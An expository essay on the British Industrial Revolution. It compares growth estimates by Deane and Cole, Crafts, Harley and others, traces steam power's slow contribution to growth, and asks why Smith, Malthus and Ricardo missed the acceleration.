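Falling prices also limited what Britain gained from selling cloth abroad. Between 1815 and 1840, cotton output and exports rose more than fivefold, while the price of cotton textiles fell by about half relative to imports. Five times as much cloth therefore bought only about two and a half times as many foreign goods. This slowed the growth of what the country could afford, though not the growth of its output. Harley argues that British consumers gained from cheaper cloth at home, while most of the benefit of the exports went to foreign buyers. He even raises the possibility that the inventions left Britain worse off, since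 it had already been exporting textiles at the old, higher prices, but his diagrams show only that this could happen.

### How much weight to give cotton

Cotton grew so much faster than other industries that estimates of total industrial growth depend heavily on its initial share of output. In Harley's 1982 figures, cotton output grew 23-fold between 1770 and 1815, while most other industries grew by 40% to 200%. If all other industries had doubled their output and cotton had started at 2% of the total in 1770, industrial output would have grown by 2.0% a year. With a starting share of 4%, the rate would have been 2.3%, and with 8%, it would have been 2.9%.

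The German economist Walther Hoffmann, who built an index of British industrial output in the 1930s, inadvertently gave cotton too much weight. He had no figures for many industries. Harley points out that Hoffmann's method in effect counted cotton twice, because it assumed that some of these industries, together about as large as cotton, had grown as fast as cotton.

Deane and Cole estimated eighteenth-century growth by extending nineteenth-century census data backward and converting nominal incomes into real ones. Crafts reworked both steps and found much slower growth. He and Harley had begun their work separately, but they compared notes in Oxford in 1982 and published a joint restatement ten years later. Mokyr compares the rival estimates in percent a year.

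| Period | Income per head: Deane and Cole | Income per head: Crafts | Industry: Hoffmann | Industry: Deane and Cole | Industry: Crafts | Industry: Harley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.62 | – |
| 1760–1800 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 2.45 | 1.24 | 1.96 | 1.6 |
| 1800–1830 | 1.61 | 0.52 | 2.70 | 4.40 | 3.00 | 3.2 |

Harley's two rates are for slightly different periods, 1770–1815 and 1815–1841.

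For 1760–1800, Crafts and Harley's industrial growth rates in this table are higher than Deane and Cole's, although Crafts and Harley are known for lowering estimates of British industrial growth. Even on Crafts's figures, industrial growth more than tripled after 1760. Income per head hardly responded because farming and services were growing more slowly and the population was growing faster.

Crafts's figures for single industries, again in percent a year, show how uneven the acceleration was.

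| Industry | 1700–1760 | 1760–1800 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 1.37 | 7.57 |
| Iron | 0.60 | 4.10 |
| Linen | 1.25 | 1.44 |
| Leather | 0.25 | 0.57 |

In 1994, Javier Cuenca Esteban argued that cotton prices had fallen faster after 1770 than Crafts and Harley thought, so the quantity of cloth had grown faster. His revision raised the estimate of industrial growth between 1770 and 1801 from the 1.27% a year in their joint paper to 2.61%. Crafts and Harley disputed his prices and replied that his figures could be right only if cotton had been a far larger part of industry in 1770 than anyone had supposed.

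The choice only modestly changes the annual growth of total GDP between 1760 and 1801, which was about 1% on Crafts's estimate and 1.4% on Cuenca's. But Mokyr calculates that over the four decades GDP would have risen by 49% at the lower rate and 75% at the higher. The population rose by about 40%, so income per head grew by about 6% or 25%. Neither is a sudden leap, but a 25% rise would have made a noticeable difference to people's lives.

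### Did only a few industries change?

The belief that most industries stood still came largely from subtracting the contributions of the best-known improving industries from national productivity growth. In 1981 the economist Deirdre McCloskey estimated that cotton, wool and worsted cloth, iron, canals, railways and shipping, the best-known improvers, had together added 0.52 percentage points a year to that growth between 1780 and 1860. Farming added another 0.12. Deane and Cole's totals implied productivity growth of 1.19% a year, so the remaining 0.55 points had to come from the rest of the economy. McCloskey concluded that improvement had become widespread.

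Crafts then lowered the total to 0.71% but kept the figures for the named industries, so the contribution of everything else fell from 0.55 percentage points to 0.07. This drop did not come from new evidence about unmeasured trades such as brewing and hat-making. Their contribution was calculated as a remainder, so it includes any error in the national total or in the figures for cotton and shipping.

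Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson attacked this reasoning in 1992. They pointed to real advances in glass, pottery, chemicals, metalworking and distilling, industries that the output indices covered badly or left out. Many of the firms were small and kept few records. Output figures in tons or yards don't easily show improvements in quality, and the estimates relied on data about adult men at a time when many manufacturers employed women and children. Berg and Hudson also rejected dividing the economy into a modern part and a traditional one. Papermakers adopted new techniques while their industry grew slowly, and coal output grew quickly although miners still worked largely by hand.

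These criticisms weaken the estimate of national growth less than they weaken the claim that other trades stagnated. Suppose the badly measured industries made up a fifth of industrial output and grew one percentage point a year faster than assumed in the indices. Industrial growth would then be 0.2 points higher, and national growth less than 0.1 points higher if industry was under half of the economy. Crafts and Harley replied that there had been "a genuine Industrial Revolution" in economic and social structure, but that manufacturing inventions had not sharply raised national growth within one generation.

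Temin (1997), in *Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution*, used trade as a test that avoided the disputed totals. Countries tend to export the goods they make relatively efficiently. If only cotton and iron had improved, these industries would have drawn in workers and pushed up British wages. Makers of soap or buttons, no more efficient than before, would then have struggled against foreign rivals, and Britain would have begun to import these goods. Instead, it went on exporting linen, glass, beer, pottery, buttons, soap, candles and paper. The share of manufactured exports other than cotton, woollens and iron fell from 44% in the mid-1790s to 28% in the mid-1830s, but partly recovered to 36% by the mid-1850s.

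Harley and Crafts answered in 2000 with a computer model of trade between Britain and the rest of the world. In the model, Britain's growing population needs more food than its limited farmland can supply cheaply, so Britain imports more. Because cotton prices are falling, cotton exports can't pay for all of this food, and other industries export more too. Harley and Crafts assumed no technical progress in a group of other traded manufactures, but exports of these goods in the model still grew 2.3-fold between 1770 and 1841, close to the actual 2.1-fold. Without the limits on farmland, they grew only 1.2-fold.

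The model shows that Temin's evidence doesn't prove progress was broad, though it doesn't prove progress was narrow. Its results depend on elasticities of substitution, which measure how easily one good can replace another. Harley admits that he and Crafts chose the values without serious statistical estimation, although plausible alternatives made little difference. Trade figures alone can't establish whether pottery exports grew because potters improved or because Britain needed to pay for wheat.

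### Testing each industry for a break

Pereira (2010), in *Localized or Generalized Growth?*, tested individual industries, mostly using Hoffmann's series, which are the most detailed for single industries. The problem with Hoffmann's weights doesn't affect these tests because they treat each industry separately.

Pereira used a method developed by the econometrician Timothy Vogelsang. For each possible break year, it measures how much better the trend fits the data if it can change in that year. It then picks the year with the largest improvement and tests whether that improvement is too large to be due to chance. In most cases the trend without a break could already curve, so a smooth acceleration would not by itself count as a break. The method finds only one break at a time, so Pereira ran it separately on 1750–1800 and 1800–1850.

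Of the 15 industries he lists for the first period, 13 have a break in growth, and 11 of those grew faster afterwards. Coal and copper have no break. All the breaks except the one in shipping fall between 1773 and 1798. If growth had been confined to cotton and iron, only those two industries should have a break before 1800, and most others should have one after 1830. The table shows some of the breaks, with growth in percent a year.

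| Industry | Break | Growth before | Growth after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woollen cloth | 1773 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Paper | 1777 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Cotton yarn | 1781 | 3.1 | 7.9 |
| Linens | 1781 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Tin | 1783 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Iron | 1790 | 1.7 | 8.1 |
| Building | 1792 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Sugar | 1797 | 1.4 | 8.4 |

Pereira concludes that growth was general, with cotton and iron in the lead. He is right that the breaks were widespread, but their sizes varied greatly. Growth rates rose by about five or six percentage points in cotton yarn and iron, but by 0.3 points or less in paper and tin. Sugar looks like a third leader only because its break comes three years before the data for that test end, and three years of fast growth are too few to show much about a trend.

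The smaller accelerations may not reflect new methods. Population growth rose by nearly 0.8 percentage points after 1770. If each person had gone on buying the same amount of cloth, growth in cloth output would have risen by as much. That would account for most of the one-point rise in woollens and about two-thirds of the rise in linens. Pereira tested output, but the dispute with Crafts and Harley was mainly about productivity.

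Pereira's results for his second period, 1800 to 1850, are less clear. Growth rose after the break in only 16 of 29 industries. In 1844, iron sped up while growth in cotton goods slowed from 5% to 1.4%. Some of the other accelerations may be recovery from the Napoleonic Wars, as Pereira acknowledges. Greasley and Oxley, who studied 26 industries between 1815 and 1860, took a middle position that fits this evidence better. They found a small number of shared trends, apparently led by cotton and iron, which affected industries to different degrees. Steam power also spread slowly from one industry to the next.

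### Lancashire in the average

The same arithmetic applies to places. Lancashire had about 6% of Britain's people in 1801. If a county with 6% of national output grows by 4% a year while the rest of the country grows by 0.5%, its output doubles in about 18 years, but national output grows by only 0.71% a year at first. People in that county would see new mills and streets every year, even though someone in Hertfordshire might notice no change.

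Mokyr cites the historian John Walton, who found nothing in earlier history to match what began in Lancashire in the 1770s. He also cites A. E. Musson's claim that Britain in 1850 was not very different from Britain in 1750. Mokyr rejects Musson's claim for the country as a whole, but grants that it is closer to the truth for southern and eastern England and the Scottish Highlands.

National averages also cancel gains against losses. Cotton mills probably helped raise men's wages in the north of England relative to the south. But machines also took work from the many women who had spun by hand, and Harley thinks their lost earnings may have outweighed the men's gains. If so, average income in these families would have changed little even though their working lives changed completely. Per-head figures also hide some of Lancashire's growth because people kept moving there. A mill that doubles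 its output by hiring twice as many workers adds a great deal to the county's production without raising its output per worker.

### How well the gradualist figures have survived

Some critics object that Crafts and Harley reworked the same data that Deane and Cole had used, which was a fair complaint in the 1990s. Broadberry and his colleagues have since rebuilt the national accounts from a much wider range of records, and they still find slow growth before the 1820s. Their series inevitably reuse some of the old industrial data, so this is not a fully independent check.

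The occupation records imply faster growth in output per industrial worker after 1760, which makes it harder to believe that only cotton and iron improved. But they don't raise the estimate of national growth. If the national total stays the same, farming and services must have done worse than the earlier estimates implied.

The gradualists' figure for national growth is therefore better supported than their picture of stagnant trades outside cotton and iron. Slow national growth is also to be expected after a sharp break in a small industry. Pereira dates the break in cotton yarn to 1781, and Crafts and Mills's trend for GDP per head turns upwards in 1822. That gap of 41 years is close to the 38 years the imaginary sector took to grow from 2% of output to 10%. The match is partly luck, since cotton grew faster than the imaginary sector and cotton prices fell, but it shows that a delay of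 several decades needs no special explanation.

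## How long steam and other inventions took to affect the whole economy

In 1769, James Watt patented his improved steam engine and Richard Arkwright patented his spinning frame. Pereira estimates that growth in British cotton yarn jumped about twelve years later, but steam added almost nothing to national growth until after 1830. Like cotton, steam started small, but for decades it was also too expensive for most of the jobs it later did.

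Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, gives estimates of the horsepower that British steam engines, waterwheels and windmills could supply. The last column is the yearly cost of one steam horsepower in a Lancashire textile mill, in the money of the time. (The 1760 cost is for a Newcomen engine at a mine, and the last one is for 1910.)

| Year | Steam | Water | Wind | Cost of one steam horsepower |
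|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | 10,000 | £33.50 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | 15,000 | £20.40 |
| 1830 | 165,000 | 165,000 | 20,000 | £20.40 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | 10,000 | £8.00 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | 5,000 | £4.00 |

Steam power grew fairly steadily, by about 5% a year from 1760 to 1830 and 6% from 1830 to 1870. But it started from so little that it did not match water power until 1830, when steam engines still made up just 1.5% of the country's capital stock. Water power also more than doubled between 1760 and 1830, because waterwheels were still cheaper for many mill owners.

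Even in 1870, mines and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services used hardly any. Steam also did not replace horses quickly. Draught animals consumed 46% more energy in 1850–59 than in 1800–09, according to Wrigley's figures on VoxEU.

### Why cheap steam took so long

A Newcomen engine burned about 30 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour. Watt's engine needed 12.5 pounds, the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century needed 5, and the best engines of the early twentieth century needed 2. The cost of steam power fell in two bursts, when Watt's engine arrived and after about 1840, with hardly any progress in Lancashire in between.

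High-pressure engines already existed during that pause. Arthur Woolf pioneered them early in the nineteenth century in Cornwall, where tin mines paid a lot for coal. By the early 1830s, Cornish improvements were saving £84,300 worth of coal a year, but Cornish engines supplied only 5–10% of British steam power. Lancashire mill owners had much cheaper coal and needed very steady power, so the new design wasn't worth its extra cost to them. That changed in the early 1840s, when engineers developed a better boiler, known as the Lancashire boiler. After 1850, physicists explained why high pressure saved fuel, and engineers put much more effort into high-pressure engines.

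Ships needed efficient engines even more than mills did, because every ton of coal on board took the place of a ton of cargo. A steamship crossed the Atlantic under continuous steam in 1838, but ships then burned about 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. By the early 1850s they burned 5, and by 1870 about 2.5. Even in 1870, steamships couldn't make a profit on voyages of more than about 3,500 miles. They could profitably reach the Far East and California only in the 1890s, after fuel use fell further and cheap steel made hulls lighter.

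Railways grew faster. By 1855, 25 years after the Liverpool and Manchester line opened, the capital invested in them equalled 30% of GDP. But this growth could not begin until there was an engine small and powerful enough to move itself.

### How much steam added to growth

In a 1978 book, the economic historian G. N. von Tunzelmann pioneered the study of how much steam engines saved the British economy, and found the savings modest. Crafts, who uses many of von Tunzelmann's cost figures, multiplies the fall in the cost of a horsepower between 1760 and 1800 by the amount of steam power in use in 1800, and gets a saving of about 0.2% of GDP. On his figures, total GDP grew by 1.7% a year after 1780, so it took about six weeks to grow by 0.2%.

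Crafts then estimates how much steam added to the yearly growth of output per worker. For engines in mines and factories, the calculation is:

steam's contribution = (steam's share of national income × growth of steam power per worker) + (saving from cheaper steam power ÷ years in the period)

The first part of the estimate measures the effect of giving each worker more steam power, and the second measures the effect of making that power cheaper. Between 1870 and 1910, for example, income from steam engines was 2.2% of national income, and horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year. Multiplying the two gives 0.09 percentage points a year. The cost of a horsepower fell by £3.90 in constant prices, which saved £37.7 million across 9.66 million horsepower, or 1.84% of GDP. Spread over forty years, that adds 0.05 points a year, for a total of 0.14.

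Crafts does similar sums for railways and steamships. These are his results in percentage points a year.

| Period | Mines and factories | Railways | Steamships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Steam explains almost none of the growth during the Industrial Revolution, but a good part of the faster growth that followed. On Broadberry and de Pleijt's figures, yearly growth in output per worker rose by 0.77 percentage points after the 1830s. Steam's contribution rose from about 0.02 points to an average of 0.3, a rise equal to roughly over a third of that increase, though the periods don't match exactly. Crafts (2004), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, attributes the whole acceleration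 in output per worker to new technology, so on his account other inventions must have supplied the rest.

These estimates may overstate steam's effect, because without steam engines people would have invested in something else. For this reason, the American economic historian Robert Fogel argued that only the savings from cheaper or better service should count. By that measure, steam adds less than 0.01 points a year before 1830, 0.04 in 1830–50, 0.21 in 1850–70 and 0.16 after that. The total is smaller than in the earlier estimates, but most of it still comes after 1850.

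They may also understate it, because they leave out any benefits that other industries got from steam without paying for them. Crafts thinks these benefits were negligible before 1850. Inventors had first developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other kinds of power, and Manchester and Birmingham had already grown large with the help of canals. Later engines supplied smoother power and let manufacturers build larger factories, so the missing benefits probably came mostly after 1850, and counting them would increase steam's estimated effect without moving it earlier.

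Historians disagree more deeply about what to compare steam with. For mines and factories, Crafts measures the saving against an older steam engine, not against having no steam at all. In his figures, steam supplied about 90% of the power by 1870. Replacing it would have taken more than two million horses, which would have needed land for fodder. Wrigley argues that this need for land would eventually have stopped growth. Both can be right, since a technology can add little to growth in any one year and still be necessary for growth to continue.

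### Coal use rose long before steam mattered

Wrigley's energy figures seem to show a much earlier change. *Changing Living Spaces* reproduces his estimates of firewood use per head. Together with his national totals, they imply the population, and so how much coal and other energy each person used. The figures below are for England and Wales, in gigajoules a year. (A tonne of good coal contains about 29 gigajoules.)

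| Decade | Coal per head | All energy per head |
|---|---|---|
| 1561–70 | 2.0 | 19.2 |
| 1600–09 | 3.2 | 16.9 |
| 1650–59 | 6.8 | 20.3 |
| 1700–09 | 14.7 | 29.6 |
| 1750–59 | 21.4 | 35.1 |
| 1800–09 | 41.4 | 52.4 |
| 1850–59 | 89.0 | 96.7 |

Coal use per head grew no faster in the age of steam than in the seventeenth century, when it rose by about 1.5% a year. Growth slowed to about 0.7% a year in the early eighteenth century, then recovered to 1.3% in the late eighteenth and about 1.5% in the first half of the nineteenth. The slowdown after 1700 resembles the one that Crafts and Mills find in GDP per head.

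Growth in total energy use per head rose from about 0.6% a year in the seventeenth century to 1.2% in the early nineteenth. This was mainly because coal had grown from a fifth of all energy to most of it, so its growth had a larger effect on the total.

Nearly all the early coal provided heat. Soft Machines' *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels* attributes the change in its title to "process heat, not steam engines". By a rough calculation, if all the steam engines of 1800 ran for 4,000 hours a year, they would have burned about 6% of the country's coal at Watt's rate of fuel use, or 14% at Newcomen's. Coal use per head is therefore a good measure of how far people had stopped depending on firewood, but a poor one of how far machines had replaced muscle. Wrigley (2016), in *Energy consumption*, writes that people and animals remained the main sources of mechanical energy until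 the early decades of the nineteenth century. He considers the Industrial Revolution accomplished only once steam engines could do a very wide range of work, which was well after coal had become the main fuel.

### Cotton mills spread quickly but ran badly

Spinning machines spread faster than steam engines because they improved far more on what they replaced. A hand spinner made one thread at a time, and the first spinning jennies roughly tripled what one worker could produce. Watt's engine competed with waterwheels, which already worked well. The real price of the finest cotton yarn fell from 1,091 pence a pound in 1785 to 76 pence in 1800, while the cost of steam power fell by less than half in forty years.

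Even so, mill owners needed decades to learn how to run the new mills. Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2020), in *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, studied this using a French government survey of 340 mechanized cotton mills in 1806 and a census covering 528 around 1840. They compared these with ironworks and paper mills, which also adopted new British methods in these decades but had brought workers to a central plant for centuries, whereas cotton spinners had worked at home.

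They measured productivity as the value of output per worker, adjusted for changing prices. The 1806 survey listed only the amount and fineness of each mill's yarn, so they multiplied the amount by the price of yarn of that fineness. In 1806 a mill at the 90th percentile produced 8.7 times as much per worker as one at the 10th percentile. By 1840 the ratio had fallen to 3.2.

Average output per worker grew by about 2.4% a year, which would more than double it in 34 years. The paper's headline figure of 82% is a difference in logarithms, equivalent to a rise of about 127%. Productivity grew by 3.9% a year at the 10th percentile and 1.0% at the 90th. Most of the gain therefore came from the disappearance of very bad mills, not from improvement at the best ones. In ironworks and paper mills, by contrast, good and bad plants improved together.

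Most of the bad mills closed instead of improving. Juhász and colleagues found that only 5% of the cotton mills from 1806 were still operating around 1840, compared with 12% of the paper mills and 38% of the ironworks in earlier surveys. They think many owners had put up the wrong kind of building, which was expensive to correct. A mill needed power on every floor and machines arranged in the order workers used them. Its walls had to withstand constant vibration, and its rooms needed plenty of light without a high risk of fire.

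The mill buildings suggest a lot of trial and error. Juhász and colleagues had the dimensions of 59 French mills. Those built before 1820 had as many as seven storeys, and their shapes ranged from a square to a building ten times as long as it was wide. Later mills mostly had about three storeys and were about half as wide as they were long. The sample is small and probably weighted towards famous mills, but other evidence also suggests trial and error. In 1806, newer mills were more productive than older ones, even after allowing for the type of machine. If owners had mainly needed practice with the machines, the older mills should have done better.

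Owners also had to learn how to manage and pay their workers. Merchants had paid home spinners by the piece, but in a mill the speed of the whole production line limited each worker's output. The historian Michael Huberman estimates that cotton-spinning firms took two generations to develop efficient ways of managing labour. The historian Sidney Pollard thought British mill design was largely standard by about 1830, roughly sixty years after Arkwright's first mill at Cromford. The French data cover only two dates, so we can't tell whether most of the improvement in France came in the 1810s or the 1830s.

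Patent records are an imperfect guide to when invention sped up, partly because engineers carried much of this learning from mill to mill in their heads. British patents do show that inventors were active in all three industries in the early nineteenth century. Out of 146 categories, spinning had the third-highest rate of patenting, metallurgy the ninth and papermaking the twenty-first, though the spinning category includes wool and linen as well as cotton. A count of patents also gives Watt's steam engine the same weight as a minor gadget, and it can rise simply because inventors have become keener to protect their ideas.

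### A long delay can end in a sudden rise

The length of steam's delay depends on which invention one starts from.

| Stage | Date | Years after Newcomen's engine | Years after Watt's patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomen's engine pumps water from a mine | 1712 | 0 | – |
| Watt patents his improved engine | 1769 | 57 | 0 |
| Boulton and Watt build an engine for a cotton mill | 1785 | 73 | 16 |
| Steam supplies as much power as water | 1830 | 118 | 61 |
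| Steam adds 0.2 points a year to growth | 1830–50 | 118–138 | 61–81 |
| Steam's contribution peaks at 0.41 points | 1850–70 | 138–158 | 81–101 |

Crafts puts the delay at about eighty years, counting from Watt's steam engine. A delay shows how long an effect took to arrive but not how quickly it then grew, so this one doesn't establish that new technology changes an economy slowly, though gradualists could cite it as evidence.

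In an imaginary country, steam power costs £30 per horsepower and gets 2% cheaper every year, while water power costs £15 everywhere. No mill owner switches for 35 years, and then all of them want to switch at once. If the cost of water power instead varies evenly from £5 at the best rivers to £25 at the worst, the first owners switch after 9 years and the last after 90. The typical owner still switches after 35 years, but the whole change takes about eighty years instead of happening suddenly.

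Britain's factories were closer to the second case, with steam replacing water power over several generations. Without railways, steam's contribution to growth rose fairly smoothly over more than a century, from 0.01 percentage points in the first of Crafts's five periods to 0.02, 0.04, 0.15 and 0.24 in the later ones. When railways are included, the contribution rises tenfold between 1800–1830 and 1830–1850. Railway capital per worker grew by almost 23% a year in the latter period, doubling about every three years.

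## What people at the time noticed

Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, the most influential British economists of the period, all expected growth to end. Cameron and others have counted this against the idea of an industrial revolution, since some of the best-informed people in Britain seem to have missed it. The argument works only if there was a change in growth that they could have noticed.

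In *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776), Smith argued that a growing stock of capital raises wages but lowers profits, because merchants who put more money into the same trades compete with one another. He thought a country could eventually acquire its "full complement of riches", meaning as much wealth as its soil, climate and position allowed. It would then stop growing, and wages and profits would be low. Smith used interest rates to judge how close a country was to this limit. The Dutch government could borrow at 2% and the English at 3%, and rates were higher still in France and Scotland. He concluded that Holland was close to it and that England had further to go.

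Malthus argued in 1798 that unchecked population multiplies by a constant factor, while food supply can at best grow by a constant amount. If both start at 1, and every 25 years population doubles while food rises by 1, population reaches 16 after a century and food only 5. Hunger or later marriage would have stopped population growth long before that.

Ricardo's version, published in 1817, depended on the quality of land. A growing population has to farm poorer soil or put more labour into the good soil, and either way each extra worker adds less food than the last. He allowed that better machinery and farming could delay the effect, but he thought it would eventually be permanent because of the laws of nature, "which have limited the productive powers of the land".

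### Was it a reasonable forecast?

Wrigley thinks all three were right about the economy they knew, which depended on plants and animals. In such an economy, growth in one use of land left less for the others. An ironmaster who needed more charcoal needed more woodland, which could not also grow wheat. Wrigley cites an estimate that Britain's plants could capture energy equal to at most about 40 million tons of coal a year, much of it out of human reach. British mines were producing over 20 million tons of coal a year by the early nineteenth century and 287 million in 1913, about seven times that maximum. Coal was already making the limited supply of land matter less while the three men were writing.

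They also had a precedent in the Dutch economy, which lost momentum towards the end of the seventeenth century despite efficient farms, free markets and large supplies of peat for breweries and brick kilns. In the 1670s about 40% of Dutch workers were in farming, 32% in industry and 28% in services, close to England's division in 1800. Smith saw England as following the same path about a century behind.

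Wrigley's defence is persuasive, although an unusually alert observer might have seen that land was becoming less of a constraint, since coal already supplied half the country's energy by 1700. But coal then provided only heat and could not replace the feed that horses needed. John Stuart Mill still worried about the limits of land in the mid-nineteenth century because manufacturers got their raw materials from it.

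### The argument over Adam Smith

Adam Smith has attracted most of the criticism. The historian Richard Koebner argued in 1959 that Smith had not seen the Industrial Revolution coming. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger went further in 1976, at a bicentenary celebration of *The Wealth of Nations* in Glasgow, and two critics protested strongly. In *Was Adam Smith a Monetarist or a Keynesian?*, Kindleberger (1984) repeated the claim that Smith was "totally unaware" of the technological changes around him, and listed this unawareness among the mistakes that even a great economist makes.

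Adam Smith explained progress mainly by the division of labour, in which each worker specializes in one small task. Sweezy notes in *Marx and the Industrial Revolution* that Smith paid little attention to machinery, but he accepts Nathan Rosenberg's argument that Joseph Schumpeter exaggerated in calling the division of labour practically the only source of progress in Smith's system.

Calling Smith "totally unaware" is too strong. His first chapter includes a story about a boy who worked the valve on an early steam engine and tied a string to it so that the engine would open and shut it instead. Smith is also easier to excuse because his book came out five years after Arkwright began spinning at Cromford and five years before growth in cotton yarn output jumped. He could have described the new mills as a curiosity, but they had not yet affected the economy much.

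### Stolen watches

When Smith did discuss recent technical progress, he chose watchmaking, which most histories of the period leave out. He wrote that 20 shillings (£1) could now perhaps buy a better watch movement, the mechanism inside the case, than £20 had bought in the mid-1600s, a 95% fall in price.

Kelly and Ó Gráda checked Adam Smith's remark against the records of the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, in *Adam Smith, Watch Prices, and the Industrial Revolution* (2015). Thieves often stole watches, and the owners told the court what they were worth. Kelly and Ó Gráda collected over 3,200 of these values from before 1810, adjusted them for inflation and fitted a trend to the years 1710–1809. The real prices of silver and gold watches both fell by 1.3% a year, or about three-quarters over a century.

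Watches were probably also getting better, so the price of a watch of constant quality must have fallen faster. If a typical silver watch of the 1770s was as good as a 75th-percentile watch of the 1710s, the real price fell by 2% a year, or 87% in a century. Kelly and Ó Gráda conclude that Smith exaggerated, though not enormously. He may have been closer to the truth than they allow, because they test a fall of 95% in a hundred years, which needs 3% a year. From the middle of the seventeenth century to 1776 is about 125 years, so 2.4% a year would be enough. Their trend starts only in 1710, so the rate of decline before then is a guess.

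The sample probably understates the fall in watch prices. Victims had to bring most prosecutions themselves, and as watches became cheaper, fewer owners of cheap ones would have bothered to prosecute. The records stop being useful after 1810 because minor thefts increasingly went to local courts.

The history of watchmaking supports the gradualist view. Most of the cost of a silver watch was labour, and average wages kept pace with prices, so output per watchmaker must have been rising by well over 1% a year. Broadberry and two colleagues estimate the figure for British industry as a whole at 0.63% a year in 1759–1801. Progress in watchmaking was steady, began before the famous textile inventions and did not depend on steam. It came from better cutting tools, better steel for springs and an extreme division of labour. In 1817 a Coventry watchmaker counted 102 branches of the trade.

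But English watchmaking had stalled by the 1820s. Watchmakers had run out of improvements under their old system of small workshops, and cheap imports were taking their customers. Smith, whose favourite example of progress was watchmaking, expected whole economies to stall in much the same way.

### Those who did notice

Many people saw that manufacturing was changing. The merchant and statistician Patrick Colquhoun wrote in 1814 that nobody could contemplate its progress over the previous thirty years "without wonder and astonishment". That period began in 1784, close to when Crafts and Mills find industrial output speeding up. In 1815 Robert Owen, who ran a large cotton mill in Scotland, wrote that the spread of manufactures was giving the country's people a new character. He credited the machines that had brought in the cotton trade with a rapid increase in wealth and population.

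In 1821 Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to the third edition of his book, because he had come to think machines could put people out of work. Mokyr points out that whether machines do this is a question that makes sense only in an industrializing country, yet Ricardo kept his theory that growth must end.

By the 1830s, some writers were celebrating Britain's technological lead. Riello and O'Brien (2004), in *Reconstructing the Industrial Revolution*, include the mathematician Charles Babbage and the chemist Andrew Ure among them. Most published comment was gloomier. Engels, for example, saw the same factories and expected a social revolution.

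Foreign visitors often noticed more than residents did. Riello and O'Brien examined about ninety travel diaries and travelogues, mostly from 1815 to 1851, and found that the writers tended to recognize a new type of economy and to dislike it. Eighteenth-century travellers had remarked on some of the same sights without any clear sense that Britain was exceptional. This suggests the change became much more visible after about 1815. However, these visitors often went to see mines, shipyards and engineering works, so their accounts are a poor guide to the country as a whole. Large parts of southern England and East Anglia still looked much as they always had.

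Historians disagree about whether the poet William Wordsworth noticed the Industrial Revolution. Mokyr lists him among the writers who referred to it unambiguously, while Riello and O'Brien list him among the famous intellectuals who seemed unaware that they were living through a transition to a modern world. Both can be right, because people could see a new mill without knowing whether the country's average income was growing faster than in their grandparents' time. Colquhoun and Owen were impressed by machines, output and wealth, but they were not comparing growth rates of income per head.

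### What they had no way of measuring

Such a comparison needs a count of the population, and Britain had no census before 1801. Until then, a significant minority of educated people believed that the population was stagnant or even shrinking, when it was growing by about 1% a year. The early censuses corrected this mistake, but they made Malthus seem more convincing, because they showed the population rising so fast that officials feared they could not afford to support the poor.

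The comparison also needs an estimate of national income, and the few that existed were unreliable. Gregory King calculated that in 1695 income per head was £7 16s. in England and £8 2s. 9d. in Holland, a Dutch lead of 4%. Wrigley cites modern estimates that put the lead at 30–40%. If those are right, King's error was roughly as large as a century of growth in British income per head at 0.27% a year, the trend rate Crafts and Mills find for 1707–1822.

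People at the time did know about wages, but even in Clark's series the buying power of wages was roughly flat from 1710 to 1810. Smith, Malthus or Ricardo would therefore have seen little sign of change in a labourer's pay.

On Crafts and Mills's estimates, nothing much was. The trend growth of GDP per head did not rise until 1822, and Ricardo died in 1823. He and his predecessors could have noticed faster growth in cotton, in population or in total output, but the lasting rise in the growth of average income came too late for them. (Economists who prefer an earlier break in productivity would disagree, though productivity was even harder to see than income.)

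### How long would the change have taken to show?

Suppose a statistician in 1822 had perfect yearly figures for GDP per head. On Crafts and Mills's estimates, trend growth jumps from 0.27% to 1.03% a year. After ten years, the extra 0.76 percentage points a year leave income per head about 7.6% higher than it would have been.

Bad harvests, wars and slumps also move income, which makes the difference hard to see. In the fitted model, a typical new shock is about 5.5% of income and fades slowly. About 53% of a departure from trend carries over to the next year, and a further 16% feeds back two years after that. Because these shocks accumulate, income in a typical year is about 7% above or below its trend. Ten years of faster growth would therefore have raised income by little more than one ordinary good year does.

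To see through the noise, the statistician fits a straight line to the years since 1822 and compares its slope with the old rate. The uncertainty in that slope shrinks as the years accumulate:

standard error of the growth rate ≈ 3.46 × *s* ÷ *n*^1.5

Here *n* is the number of years, and *s* is the size of a shock after adding up its lasting effects. That size is 5.46 ÷ (1 − 0.531 − 0.159), or about 17.6%. By convention, a difference is statistically significant once it reaches 1.96 times its standard error. A difference of 0.76 points becomes significant after about 29 years.

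That figure is slightly too high because the formula counts the full lasting effect of every shock, even when part of it falls outside the years being studied. Working through the persistence year by year brings the answer down to 24 years. But 24 years gives the statistician only an even chance of finding the change, because random variation could make the measured slope too high or too low. For a four-in-five chance, he needs 32 years.

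The size of the shocks matters more than either correction. Crafts and Mills use a single estimate for the whole period from 1270 to 1913, which includes the large swings of the Middle Ages. Broadberry finds that bad years later became fewer and milder, so 5.5% is probably too high for the nineteenth century. The table shows how much difference smaller shocks would make.

| Typical yearly shock | Years for an even chance | Years for a four-in-five chance |
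|---|---|---|
| 5.5% of income | 24 | 32 |
| Half that | 13 | 18 |

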